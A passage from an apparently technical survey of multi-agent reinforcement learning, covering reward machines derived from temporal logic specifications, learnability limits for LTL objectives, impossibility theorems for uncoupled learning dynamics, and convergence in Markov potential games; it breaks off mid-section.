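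One of their test tasks is much like the door example. Agent 1 presses a yellow button, which lets agent 2 reach a green one. That opens the way for agent 3, and agents 2 and 3 then press a red button together so that agent 1 can reach the goal. The formula is only ⟨⟨all⟩⟩ (true U goal), which means the team can eventually reach the goal. It doesn't mention the order of the buttons, because walls enforce the order and the abstract model records this. So an error in the model can spoil the task even if the formula is right.

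The procedure has four steps:

1. A model checker called MCMAS searches the abstract model for a team strategy that makes the formula true. An agent has to choose the same action in any two situations that it cannot tell apart.
2. The strategy produces a chain of high-level actions. Replacing each action with its effects turns the chain into the team machine, and an extra error state covers violations of any condition that has to hold throughout.
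3. Merging the states that an agent cannot distinguish gives that agent's own machine.
4. Each agent trains alone and learns which low-level moves accomplish its high-level steps.

On every sequence of events that can arise when the team follows the strategy, the local machines together pay the same rewards as the team machine. This makes a separate bisimulation check unnecessary. From this result, Varricchione and colleagues derive bounds on the team's success. If agent i completes its part with probability Vᵢ, the probability V that a team of n agents completes an "until" task satisfies

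max{0, V₁ + … + Vₙ − (n − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, Vₙ}.

Three robots that each succeed with probability 0.9 therefore succeed as a team with probability between 0.7 and 0.9. For ten such robots, the lower bound is 0, so the theorem does not guarantee the team any chance of success.

Each Vᵢ in this formula is the probability of success when all the agents act together. A robot that always reaches its button when it trains alone may get stuck behind another robot in a narrow corridor, so its solo success rate can't simply go into the formula. Varricchione and colleagues interpret the theorem as showing that training agents individually or together makes no difference to success, which is more than the inequality supports. The method also assumes that the abstract model is "safe", meaning that for every high-level transition there is a joint policy that eventually brings it about from every matching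 low-level state. They acknowledge that a useful model with this property may not exist.

In the button task, and in a task where ten agents first meet and then go to separate goals, the generated machines worked about as well as the ones Neary and colleagues wrote by hand. A team of 25 agents still learned the meeting task, but MCMAS took 23 hours to find a strategy. The agents in these tests used Q-learning with a constant learning rate of 0.8. The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the rate to fall over time, so the only evidence that these agents learn the task is experimental.

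A single-agent test showed a drawback of committing to one strategy. The agent had to bring coffee and mail to an office without breaking any decorations. The generated machine required it to fetch the mail first, while a hand-written machine allowed either order. With plain Q-learning, the agent learned faster using the generated machine, but the hand-written one did better with an algorithm that also learns from what would have happened in the machine's other states.

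The last test used a continuous world in which two pursuers had to catch three moving targets in a set order, the last one together. Agents trained separately with generated reward machines learned the task, but a centrally trained pair never completed it in 20 million steps. This comparison does not isolate the effect of separate training, because the central pair received the same rewards but had no reward machine to track progress through the task.

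### Learning several formulas together

These agents can train separately because the model checker has already chosen one strategy for all of them. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021) instead let agents learn together without an abstract model. Their algorithm, Almanac, takes any number of LTL formulas, each with a weight, and looks for a joint policy that maximises the weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying them.

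LTL formulas concern infinite runs, so Almanac translates each one into a Büchi automaton, which accepts runs that visit certain accepting states infinitely often. The agents learn in an enlarged game whose state includes the state of every automaton. Visits to accepting states earn reward, but ordinary discounting would distort the objective. Suppose that one plan for the door task succeeds with probability 0.6 after 5 steps, while a slower plan always succeeds after 20. With a single reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.9, the quick plan is worth 0.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.35, and the slower plan is worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The agents would therefore learn the quick plan, even though it is less likely to satisfy the formula.

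Almanac avoids this by discounting only when it gives a reward. Each visit to an accepting state earns a reward of 1 and multiplies all later rewards by γ. A run with infinitely many such visits earns a total of 1/(1 − γ), and a run with f visits earns (1 − γᶠ)/(1 − γ).

The discount factor γ still has to be close enough to 1. Suppose one policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.3 and otherwise earns nothing, while another never satisfies it but always makes five accepting visits. At γ = 0.9, the first policy is worth 3 and the second about 4.1, so the agents prefer the one that always fails. At γ = 0.99, the values are 30 and about 4.9. Hammond and colleagues prove that a large enough γ always exists. In this example, γ must exceed 0.7^(1/5), or about 0.931. In general, the threshold depends on how likely the best policies are to satisfy the formulas, which a designer doesn't know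 before training.

When steps are not discounted, value estimates can also stay too high forever in a loop without rewards, because the learner bases its estimate for each state on its estimate for the next one. Almanac therefore delays updating an estimate until a reward arrives or the run reaches a state with an estimated value of zero.

In the first of the convergence theorem's two versions, each agent stores only its own policy, and Almanac converges to a local optimum, up to an approximation error. A local optimum here is an equilibrium, which may be a poor one. Suppose the door has two pairs of buttons, a and b, and the robots get one attempt. Pair a always works, pair b works half the time, and mismatched choices never work. This is the team game with its payoffs halved, so both robots choosing b is again an equilibrium. The theorem requires the agents to start out choosing at random,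 which favours pair a here, but it does not guarantee the better equilibrium in general. If the robots did settle on pair b, the fault would lie in the learning, because the formula "eventually pass the door" specifies the task correctly.

Convergence to a global optimum requires each agent to store the whole team's policy and use the same random seed. All agents then compute the same joint action and each carries out its own part, which amounts to running several copies of one central controller.

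Both versions also require that the agents can reach every state of the enlarged game from every other, whatever their policies. The machine never leaves the door task's error state, so the task violates this condition unless the restarts between training episodes count as transitions.

To test Almanac, Hammond and colleagues generated random games with 2 to 1,024 states, one to five agents and one or two formulas. After 5,000 episodes, they compared the agents' weighted probability of success with the true optimum, computed by a program called PRISM. Across the 75 combinations of settings for which PRISM finished, the gap averaged about 0.21 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.54. The largest gap occurred in games with two agents and only two states. These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the limit of infinite training, but they show how far from optimal the agents can be after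 a fixed amount of training.

### When each agent has its own specification

When agents have separate goals, satisfying one can prevent another from being satisfied. Jothimurugan and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, give each agent its own formula and look for an ε-equilibrium in which the agents' probabilities of success have a high total. In their example, four cars meet at an intersection. The green and orange cars must each cross before the black car to meet their goals. The blue car must do the same while staying a car length ahead of green and orange, and the black car must cross before green and orange. At most three cars can succeed, for instance if the black car waits. But the blue car has to leave a gap behind it, and the black car can reach its goal by pulling into that gap, so the algorithm rejects this plan. It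 eventually returns an equilibrium in which only the black and blue cars succeed.

The algorithm works in two phases, the first of which produces a ranked list of candidates. For every subset of the agents, the algorithm combines their formulas into a graph of subgoals and learns a joint policy for each edge, treating all agents as one learner. Chains of these policies lead to the final goals, and simulations estimate the total for each chain.

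The second phase starts at the top of the list and checks whether the threat of punishment can deter agents from deviating from each candidate plan. Agents follow the plan as long as everyone else does, but if agent j deviates, the others punish j by minimising its probability of success. For each agent, the algorithm translates its formula into a reward machine and solves the resulting zero-sum game between that agent and all the others. This gives the highest probability of success that the agent could secure by deviating. If the estimates are accurate to within δ, a candidate passes when no agent's estimated probability after deviating exceeds its probability under the plan by more than ε − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, an agent that succeeds half the time under the plan may have an estimate of at most 0.58. Its true value is then at most 0.60, which is within the tolerance ε.

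Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that any joint policy the algorithm returns is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − p, where the user chooses p. The algorithm may return nothing, and they do not prove that the returned policy has the highest possible total. In their experiments, the algorithm found equilibria with high totals, while the existing methods they tested found either no equilibrium or one with a lower total.

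The number of samples needed for the check grows with the cube of the number of states and the fourth power of the length of a run, so doubling the length of a run requires about sixteen times as many samples. The first phase learns up to the order of (k² + 1)ⁿ edge policies for n agents with formulas of size k. For formulas of size 3, this is 10,000 policies with four agents and a million with six. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state it has already reached, which is impossible with physical cars on a road.

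This guarantee is for a central planner. One learner trains the whole team and gives the agents finished policies, which include threats. To carry out a threat, an agent has to observe the other agents' actions and know what the plan required the others to do. The theorem doesn't cover agents that keep learning after they receive the plan.

### What a fixed amount of data cannot settle

Jothimurugan and colleagues can bound the number of samples partly because every run ends after a fixed number of steps. Yang and colleagues prove that such a limit is essential without further knowledge of the environment. Under the standard definition they use, a formula is learnable if a learner can return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of success is within ε of the best, and the number of samples it needs is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.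 They show that an LTL formula is learnable if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "φ holds for the next two steps" is therefore learnable, but "always φ" and "eventually φ" are not.

A two-state example shows why, and *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a version of it. A robot has to hold a button forever and can use either of two grips. One never slips, while the other slips with probability p at each step, and once it slips the robot cannot get back to the button. The safe grip satisfies the formula with probability 1, but the other satisfies it with probability 0 for any p > 0, because the robot is certain to slip at some point in an infinite run.

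The robot doesn't know which grip is which. In N trials, the probability that it never slips is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. If it hasn't slipped, the data look the same whichever grip is safe, so any rule for choosing must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. The probability of error in that case is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping this below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p),

which is the bound that Yang and colleagues derive for a similar pair of environments. For δ = 0.05 it gives:

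| Probability of slipping per step | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million |

However many trials the designer fixes in advance, they will be too few if p is small enough. The same limit applies to teams, since a team under one controller can face the same choice between two joint actions. Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms and found that the number of samples needed for a reliable result rose steeply as p fell.

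Discounted rewards do not have this problem. If the robot earns 1 for every step on the button, with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0000001, the safe grip is worth 100 and the other about 99.999, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. The difficulty comes from "always", which makes a first failure after millions of steps as bad as an immediate one.

One remedy is to add a deadline. The task "robot 3 passes the door eventually" is not learnable in this sense, but it becomes learnable if the robot must pass within 1,000 steps. In the button experiments, Varricchione and colleagues counted a test as a failure if the task was unfinished after 1,000 steps, so in practice they measured success at a task with a deadline. Yang and colleagues list other remedies, such as accepting the best accuracy that a given budget allows (which may be none) or giving the temporal operators a weaker meaning.

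Extra knowledge of the environment can restore a bound without changing the formula. Perez and colleagues assume that the learner knows the environment's ε-recurrence time, T. Under a policy that chooses one fixed action in each state, the system eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps needed for the system to visit every state in such a group twice with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever such policy it follows. A run of T steps is usually long enough to show how the infinite run will turn out. In the grip example with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000.

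The ω-PAC algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until that count reaches a threshold, it assumes in its model that the action leads to certain success. It computes the best policy in this optimistic model, follows it for T steps, updates the counts and repeats. The optimism leads it to try actions that it hasn't tried enough. Once it has sufficiently sampled every state-action pair that the current policy can reach within T steps, it stops and returns that policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy is within 6ε of optimal, and the number of samples is polynomial in T and the usual quantities.

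A designer who doesn't know T can calculate an upper limit on it from the smallest positive transition probability in the environment, but this limit can be very loose. In the grip example, the limit is about 15 million steps, compared with the actual 3,000. In the worst case the limit grows exponentially with the number of states, so a bound that is polynomial in T can still be impractical.

ω-PAC is also an algorithm for a single learner. A team could use it through a central controller that chooses joint actions, but with five moves per robot there are 125 joint actions for three robots and nearly ten million for ten. If the robots learn separately instead, each robot's changing policy alters the transition probabilities that the others are trying to estimate, and a recurrence time calculated for a fixed environment no longer applies.

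## What no learning rule can guarantee in every game

The most useful guarantee would let a designer install the same learning rule in every agent and know that the agents would reach an equilibrium in any game. Game theorists have proposed dozens of rules since the 1950s, but nobody has found a practical one that does this. Several theorems explain much of this failure. Their conditions matter as much as their conclusions, because a designer can often recover a guarantee by violating one of the conditions.

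### Payoffs that other agents cannot see

A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent updates from its own payoffs and observed play, without knowing the other agents' payoff functions. Independent Q-learning has this property. Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q does not, because each agent also estimates what the others earn. In continuous time, an uncoupled rule has the form

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x is the current joint policy, xᵢ is agent i's part of it and uᵢ is agent i's own payoff function.

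Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no smooth rule of this form converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The proof does not assume that the agents pursue their own interests or behave sensibly. The obstacle is that the agents do not know each other's payoff functions. If they did, they could calculate the equilibrium and move straight towards it.

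One version of the proof uses three agents that each choose left or right. Agent 1 wants to choose differently from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. An agent that fails gets 0. If agent i succeeds, it gets 1 for choosing right and aᵢ for choosing left, where aᵢ is close to 1.

The three agents cannot all succeed at once, so the game has no pure equilibrium. In its only equilibrium, all three randomise. If agent 2 plays left with probability x₂, agent 1 expects a₁(1 − x₂) from left and x₂ from right. Agent 1 is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires

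x₂ = a₁ / (1 + a₁).

This is 0.5 if a₁ is 1, and about 0.524 if a₁ is 1.1. Agent 2's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on agent 1's payoff, which agent 2 cannot see.

Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) explain in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* how this ignorance leads to instability. If a₂ and a₃ stay at 1 while a₁ varies from 0.9 to 1.1, agents 1 and 3 always have an equilibrium strategy of 0.5, while agent 2's varies from about 0.474 to 0.524. A rule that converges in all these games must stay still at each of these equilibria. But agent 2's own payoffs never change, so it follows the same rule in every game. Therefore, in the game where every aᵢ is 1, agent 2's strategy must stay wherever it is in this range while the others play 0.5. If a disturbance moves it from 0.5 to 0.51, the rule does not move it back.

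The same reasoning applies to agents 1 and 3. The Jacobian is a three-by-three table that records how a small shift in each agent's strategy changes each agent's rate of movement. Its diagonal entries, which measure the effect of an agent's own shift on its own movement, are all zero here. The sum of the diagonal entries always equals the sum of the table's eigenvalues, whose real parts give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. The equilibrium is stable in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense only if all these real parts are negative, which is impossible here because they sum to zero.

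One example is the replicator dynamic, in which an agent shifts probability towards actions that earn more than its current average. In this game its eigenvalues are −0.5 and 0.25 ± 0.43i. They sum to zero, and the pair with positive real parts makes play spiral away from the equilibrium.

The theorem covers deterministic rules that depend only on the current strategies. It would still hold if a few unusual games were excluded, because the proof needs only games with payoffs arbitrarily close to those of the example. Uncoupled rules can still succeed in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that restricting the family gives the agents information about one another. In a zero-sum game, for instance, an agent's own payoffs determine its opponent's.

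A designer might not want the three-agent equilibrium anyway, because it gives each agent only 0.5 per round. Suppose a mediator picks at random among the six joint actions in which the agents do not all match, and privately tells each agent its part. An agent that hears "left" knows that its target will play right with probability 2/3, so it does best to follow the advice, and each agent averages 2/3 per round. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by departing from its advice after hearing it. Some uncoupled rules converge to the set of correlated equilibria, although they need not reach this one.

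### Agents that forecast

The argument need not apply to an agent that remembers more than the current strategies. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study agents that keep extra internal variables alongside their strategies. These variables might track how fast an agent's payoffs are changing, so that the agent can act on a forecast of them. The rule remains uncoupled because the agent still uses only its own payoffs.

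Suppose the three agents follow the replicator dynamic but replace each payoff with its current value plus twice its rate of change. If they measure these rates accurately, the eigenvalues become −0.25 and −0.25 ± 0.43i, and play spirals towards the equilibrium. The earlier proof no longer applies, because the internal variables add rows to the Jacobian whose diagonal entries can be negative.

Toonsi and Shamma prove more generally that, under a regularity condition, each isolated equilibrium in which every agent uses all its actions has some higher-order uncoupled rule that converges to it from nearby starting points. But no single rule works for all of these equilibria, because they construct pairs of games such that any rule that learns the mixed equilibrium of one cannot learn that of the other. The designer therefore needs to know something about the game before choosing the rule. Some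 equilibria can be learned only by rules whose internal variables are unstable on their own, and an agent using such a rule may not find its best reply even when its payoffs stop changing.

For the simpler smoothed best-reply rules, So and Ma prove in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria Are Collectively Rational* that, under mild conditions, a uniformly stable mixed equilibrium is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning no joint change would make every agent better off. The team game fits this pattern. Its mixed equilibrium, where each agent plays a with probability 1/3, gives each agent a payoff of only 2/3, and learners that start slightly off it move away.

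However, the theorem holds only up to strategic equivalence, which ignores any part of an agent's payoff that the agent cannot influence. Suppose agent 1 gets 1 if two coins match and −1 if they differ, while agent 2 gets the opposite. In equilibrium both randomise evenly and average 0, and no change could help both. Now suppose each agent also gets 10 whenever the other shows heads. Neither agent can affect its own bonus, so a rule that compares the payoffs of an agent's own actions behaves as before. The agents now average 5 each, although they would get 11 and 9 if both always showed heads, so a learnable equilibrium can still be worse for everyone than another outcome.

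### Random search and best replies

Randomness offers another way around the impossibility, at least for pure equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that, with suitable uncoupled rules, agents that experiment at random and remember only the last two rounds reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one. Under one such rule, an agent repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and that action was a best reply, and otherwise picks an action at random. Once the agents have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, none of them changes its action again.

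This amounts to exhaustive search. With 20 agents and two actions each, there are over a million joint actions. If only one is an equilibrium, agents that all choose at random have about a one in a trillion chance of playing it in two given successive rounds.

If a game has a pure equilibrium, agents can usually reach one by reacting only to the last round. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery, Scott and Tarbush) calls a game connected if best-reply moves by one agent at a time can lead from any joint action that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. It proves that, among games with a pure equilibrium and no tied payoffs, almost all games with many agents are connected. In a connected game, each agent can keep its action with probability 1/2 and otherwise switch to its best reply to the last round. The agents will eventually follow one of the paths to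 a pure equilibrium and stay there. No rule that reacts only to the last round can achieve this in every game with a pure equilibrium.

The agents have to see one another's actions for this to work. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong cite a theorem by Babichenko that no rule can reach pure equilibria in almost all the games that have them if agents can't see the others' actions, though such rules can reach approximate equilibria.

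Connectivity does not help the agents find the better equilibrium. Suppose they start the team game with agent 1 playing a and agent 2 playing b. If agent 1 is the first to switch actions alone, they end up at the equilibrium worth 1. If agent 2 is the first, they end up at the one worth 2. Each outcome has probability 1/2. The agents are also equally likely to end up both hunting stag or both hunting hare if they start the stag hunt with mismatched actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, they always end up defecting.

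### A game whose equilibria form a loop

So far the obstacle has been hidden payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, prove an impossibility that holds even if every agent knows the whole game. It uses the following payoff table:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

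Because many of the payoffs tie, the equilibria form a closed loop in the space of joint policies. If a continuous rule drew play from every starting point to this loop, in the strict sense that Milionis and colleagues require, it would gradually squeeze the whole space into a thin band around the loop. But the space is solid, like a ball, and no continuous motion can squeeze a ball into a ring in this way without tearing a hole in it. So play from some starting points must stay away from the loop.

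The theorem covers every deterministic, continuous rule in which the current joint policy alone determines the next, which excludes rules that use memory or chance. It also uses a demanding definition of convergence, which requires the Nash equilibria to be exactly the points to which play can return when arbitrarily small errors are allowed along the way.

Milionis and colleagues show that this obstacle disappears in games without such coincidences in the payoffs. In those games, a rule that moves play straight towards one chosen equilibrium meets even this strict definition, if play slows down wherever the agents have little to gain by deviating. They also prove that, in a non-negligible share of games, no learning rule can meet the version of the definition for approximate equilibria, which requires play to be able to return to every ε-equilibrium and to no other point. Their numerical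 results support this impossibility for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A rule that heads for one exact equilibrium fails this requirement, even though no agent can gain by deviating there.

Agents can still cooperate despite the theorem, even in the game above. Both get their highest possible payoff, 1, when they both choose action 1. For each agent, action 1 is at least as good as either alternative, whatever the other does. Agents that steadily shift all their probability to action 1 therefore reach the best outcome from every starting point, and each needs to know only its own payoffs. However, they cannot satisfy a definition that treats the whole loop as the target.

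### Rules that exist but are hard to compute

Biggar and colleagues ask whether agents could compute a rule that converges in one of the more lenient senses. They call a rule locally tractable if the time to compute a single step grows at most polynomially with the size of the game, though the number of steps may still be enormous.

Even this modest requirement rules out heading straight for an equilibrium in every game, unless P = PPAD, which most computer scientists believe is false. P is the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, and PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. If agents always headed straight for an equilibrium, it would lie on the line through their current point in their direction of travel. Biggar and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding equilibria on a given line. If the agents could also compute their direction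 quickly, doing so once would be enough to find an equilibrium of any game in polynomial time, which would imply P = PPAD.

A second construction divides the space among several equilibria, so which one play reaches depends on where it starts. This construction is also intractable, unless a different and equally unlikely equality between complexity classes holds. More generally, Biggar and colleagues prove that for any rule with the steadily falling score their stricter definition requires, the rule and the score cannot both be easy to compute in all games, unless PPAD equals a smaller class called CLS.

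Whether a locally tractable rule can exist without such a score remains open. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if one did converge to Nash equilibrium in every game, P would equal PPAD. They also show why the conjecture will be hard to prove. The usual method would be to evaluate the rule at a limited number of points and compute an equilibrium from the results. Assuming that P and PPAD differ, they construct rules that converge but whose values at those points don't help compute an equilibrium.

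These results concern the worst cases as games grow. The stag hunt is simple enough to solve by hand, and a designer with a small payoff table can calculate the equilibria and choose one.

### The cost of finding out what others want

Limits on communication, unlike computational limits, do not depend on conjectures about complexity classes. In *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) ask how many bits two agents must exchange to find an ε-equilibrium, for a small fixed ε. Each agent is assumed to know its own payoffs and have unlimited computing power.

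With N actions each, the agents must exchange at least Nᶜ bits, where c is a positive constant. With n agents and two actions each, the number of bits grows exponentially in n, even if a small fraction of the agents may play badly. These bounds also limit how fast an uncoupled rule can converge. In each round, an agent reveals only its action, which takes about log₂ N bits to report. If the rule converged in a few rounds, the agents could simulate it by exchanging fewer bits than the bounds require. Extra memory, forecasts or randomness cannot help, because the agents still have to learn about one another's payoffs through play.

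For two agents, *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) raises the lower bound on communication to almost N². A payoff table has N² entries, so in the worst case the agents can do little better than send each other their entire tables. Rougher approximations need much less communication. Babichenko and Rubinstein cite a protocol for a tolerance of about 0.38 whose communication grows only as a power of log N.

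Describing an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. A description of an approximate equilibrium needs only about log² N bits, and the agents can check it with constant communication. For N = 1,000, log² N is about 100, while a payoff table has a million entries. A mediator who already knows a suitable equilibrium could therefore save the agents nearly all the work of finding one.

### Finding an equilibrium with good welfare

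A designer who settles for coarse correlated equilibrium avoids these problems, because no-regret learners quickly approach the set of these equilibria. But the set may contain both good and bad outcomes. In *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, Barman and Ligett (2015) ask whether an efficient algorithm can at least avoid the worst ones.

Some games with many agents, such as traffic networks, can be described briefly even though their full payoff tables would be too large to write out. For 30 agents with two actions each, the table would have over a billion cells. In such games, finding a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one is NP-hard. An efficient method for finding one would also efficiently solve many other problems for which computer scientists believe no efficient method exists.

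With ten agents, their construction starts with a game in which it is hard to tell whether any joint action has a total payoff of at least 10. It then changes the payoffs so that each agent gets a tenth of the total, and gives every agent an extra action, "opt out". An agent that opts out alone gets 1, and the others get 0. If several opt out, each of them gets 0.1, and the rest get 0.

Everyone opting out is an equilibrium with a total of 1, since an agent that returned alone would get 0. If the original game has a joint action worth at least 10, the best such action is also an equilibrium, because each agent gets at least the 1 it could get by opting out. If there is no such action, every original joint action gives each agent less than 1, so the agents would rather opt out, and no coarse correlated equilibrium has a total above 1. Finding out whether the agents can do better than the worst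 equilibrium therefore means solving the original hard problem.

The result extends to approximate coarse correlated equilibria and to potential games, where separate learners usually do well. But it limits only learners' speed, not what they can eventually achieve. Barman and Ligett mention learning rules that reach Pareto-optimal outcomes in the long run, though without a polynomial bound on the time. They also give an efficient algorithm for near-optimal correlated equilibria in games where each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and a short summary of everyone's actions.

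Anagnostides and Sandholm (2023), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, identify another exception. Let x\* be a joint policy with the highest total payoff, OPT, and let W(x) be the total payoff of x. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if every joint policy x satisfies

u₁(x₁\*, x₋₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ\*, x₋ₙ) ≥ λ · OPT − μ · W(x).

Each term on the left is what one agent would get if it alone switched to its part of x\*. At an equilibrium, no agent gains from such a switch, so W(x) is at least as large as the left-hand side. Hence W(x) ≥ λ · OPT − μ · W(x), which means the total at every equilibrium is at least λ/(1 + μ) times the highest total.

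Anagnostides and Sandholm prove that if this fraction approaches 1 fast enough as the number of agents grows, certain no-regret learners approach a joint policy in which almost all agents are close to a best reply. This condition can hold in large markets, where each participant has little influence on the others. The stag hunt cannot meet it, because both agents hunting hare is an equilibrium with half the highest total. The theorem therefore helps in games where every equilibrium is nearly efficient, but not in games where the agents have to find a good equilibrium among worse ones.

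### What standard algorithms reach in stochastic games

In games with several states, even coarse correlated equilibrium can be hard to compute. Its natural extension to these games, the stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium, assigns each state one fixed distribution over joint actions, such that no agent gains by committing beforehand to a different policy. D'Andrea and Light cite a proof by Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang that computing even an approximate version is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

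This is true even with two agents that take turns. Only one agent acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and the looser concept loses the advantage that makes it easy to compute in one-state games. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an efficient method for computing equilibrium policies that change over time, but these prescribe the whole sequence of future policies in advance, which ordinary learners do not do.

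D'Andrea and Light instead start from what ordinary learners do. They define a regret that compares an agent's choice at each visit to a state with every fixed action available there. The comparison changes only the present action, with everyone following their current policies afterwards. This regret goes to zero if the agents can keep their ordinary regret low in each state and accurately estimate the value of the current joint policy. The long-run frequencies of states and policies then approach the set of Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibria.

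They prove this for two algorithms. One is an actor–critic method that learns from a single continuous run. The critic estimates the value of the current joint policy while the actor adjusts the agent's choices in each state. The agents see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs or policies, and they explore less over time. The expected regret falls at a polynomial rate, which is slower if some states can be reached only through several exploratory choices.

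The inverse-cube-root bound on the expected error applies to the other algorithm, a policy-gradient method that keeps the joint policy fixed during each episode. Each agent observes only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs.

A public-investment game shows how loose the resulting guarantee is. Each agent receives a reward of 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad state. Investing reduces an agent's reward by 0.5. The probability of moving from the bad state to the good state is the number of investors divided by three. The good state lasts for another step with probability 3/4 whatever the agents do, so nobody invests there. The discount factor is 0.8.

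In the bad state, an agent prefers to invest exactly when the other invests with probability below 1/2. The game has three stationary equilibria: only agent 1 invests, only agent 2 invests, or each invests with probability 1/2. When play starts in the bad state, all three give the agents a combined return of 2.5. If both always invested there, their combined return would be about 3.57, but either would gain by stopping.

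D'Andrea and Light's equilibrium concept allows many other investment rates. In one case, for half of the visits to the bad state, agent 1 invests with probability 2/3 and agent 2 never invests, and for the other half they swap roles. Neither agent would gain by committing to one fixed action in that state. But each of these joint policies has a combined return of only about 1.92, so learners can satisfy the guarantee and still do worse than at any of the three stationary Nash equilibria.

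A sharper analysis using only the same two properties could not exclude this case, because D'Andrea and Light prove that for every equilibrium of their kind, some algorithms with low regret and accurate value estimates converge to it. A designer who wants a better outcome must use another property of the algorithm or the game. In one class of games with many agents, where each agent has only a small influence on the next state, the average play of both algorithms comes close to a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium, given some conditions on exploration and starting states.

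### Assumptions that can restore a guarantee

None of these theorems rules out cooperation in a particular game. In the stag hunt and the team game, simple uncoupled rules converge to the cooperative outcome from nearby starting points. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, better learning makes defection more certain.

One option is to restrict the game, for example by giving all agents the same reward. Each agent then knows the others' payoffs from its own, whereas Hart and Mas-Colell's proof depends on agents not knowing them. This restriction can ensure that the agents converge, but in the team game they may still converge to b.

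The agents can coordinate their exploration to avoid the worse equilibrium. For instance, they can try the same joint policy for an agreed period and then signal whether they are satisfied. They learn about one another's payoffs faster this way than through independent play, but searching through many joint policies can still take a very long time.

A designer who can pay or fine the agents can change the game's equilibria. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, a fine of 3 for defecting lowers those payoffs to 2 and −2. Cooperating earns 3 and 0, so it is then better whatever the other agent does.

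Without outside payments, repeated play can provide the incentive to cooperate if agents respond to earlier moves. Against tit-for-tat with a discount factor of 0.9, constant cooperation yields a discounted payoff of 30 and constant defection only 14. But constant defection by both agents remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the designer still has to explain how the learners come to cooperate.

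## Games in which independent learners converge

In a team game, the common reward tracks every agent's incentives. In a wider class of games, the agents' rewards may differ, but a single function still tracks all their incentives. When each agent in these games follows its own reward, the agents provably reach an equilibrium, though it may be a bad one.

### One function for every agent's incentives

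Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as a stochastic game with a function Φ, the potential, that satisfies

Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every starting state and all policies. When one agent changes its policy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. It follows that each return has the form Vᵢ(π) = Φ(π) + Uᵢ(π₋ᵢ), where the second term depends only on the other agents' policies. In a team game, Φ is the common return and every Uᵢ is zero.

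All three small games have a potential. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first agent to abandon mutual cooperation gains 2 and the second then gains 1 by following, so the potential rises from 0 to 2 to 3. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Potential | both cooperate, hunt stag or play a | actions differ | both defect, hunt hare or play b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 2 | **3** |
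| Stag hunt | 1 | 0 | **2** |
| Team game | **2** | 0 | 1 |

The potential measures incentives, not welfare. In the first two games, it is highest at the outcome a designer would want to avoid.

### Why policy gradient converges

Suppose that each agent stores its policy as a table of probabilities and repeatedly makes the update

πᵢ ← Proj[πᵢ + η ∇ᵢVᵢ(π)],

where η is the step size, ∇ᵢVᵢ is the gradient of agent i's return with respect to its own probabilities, and Proj moves the result to the nearest valid probabilities. All agents update at once, and each uses only its own return.

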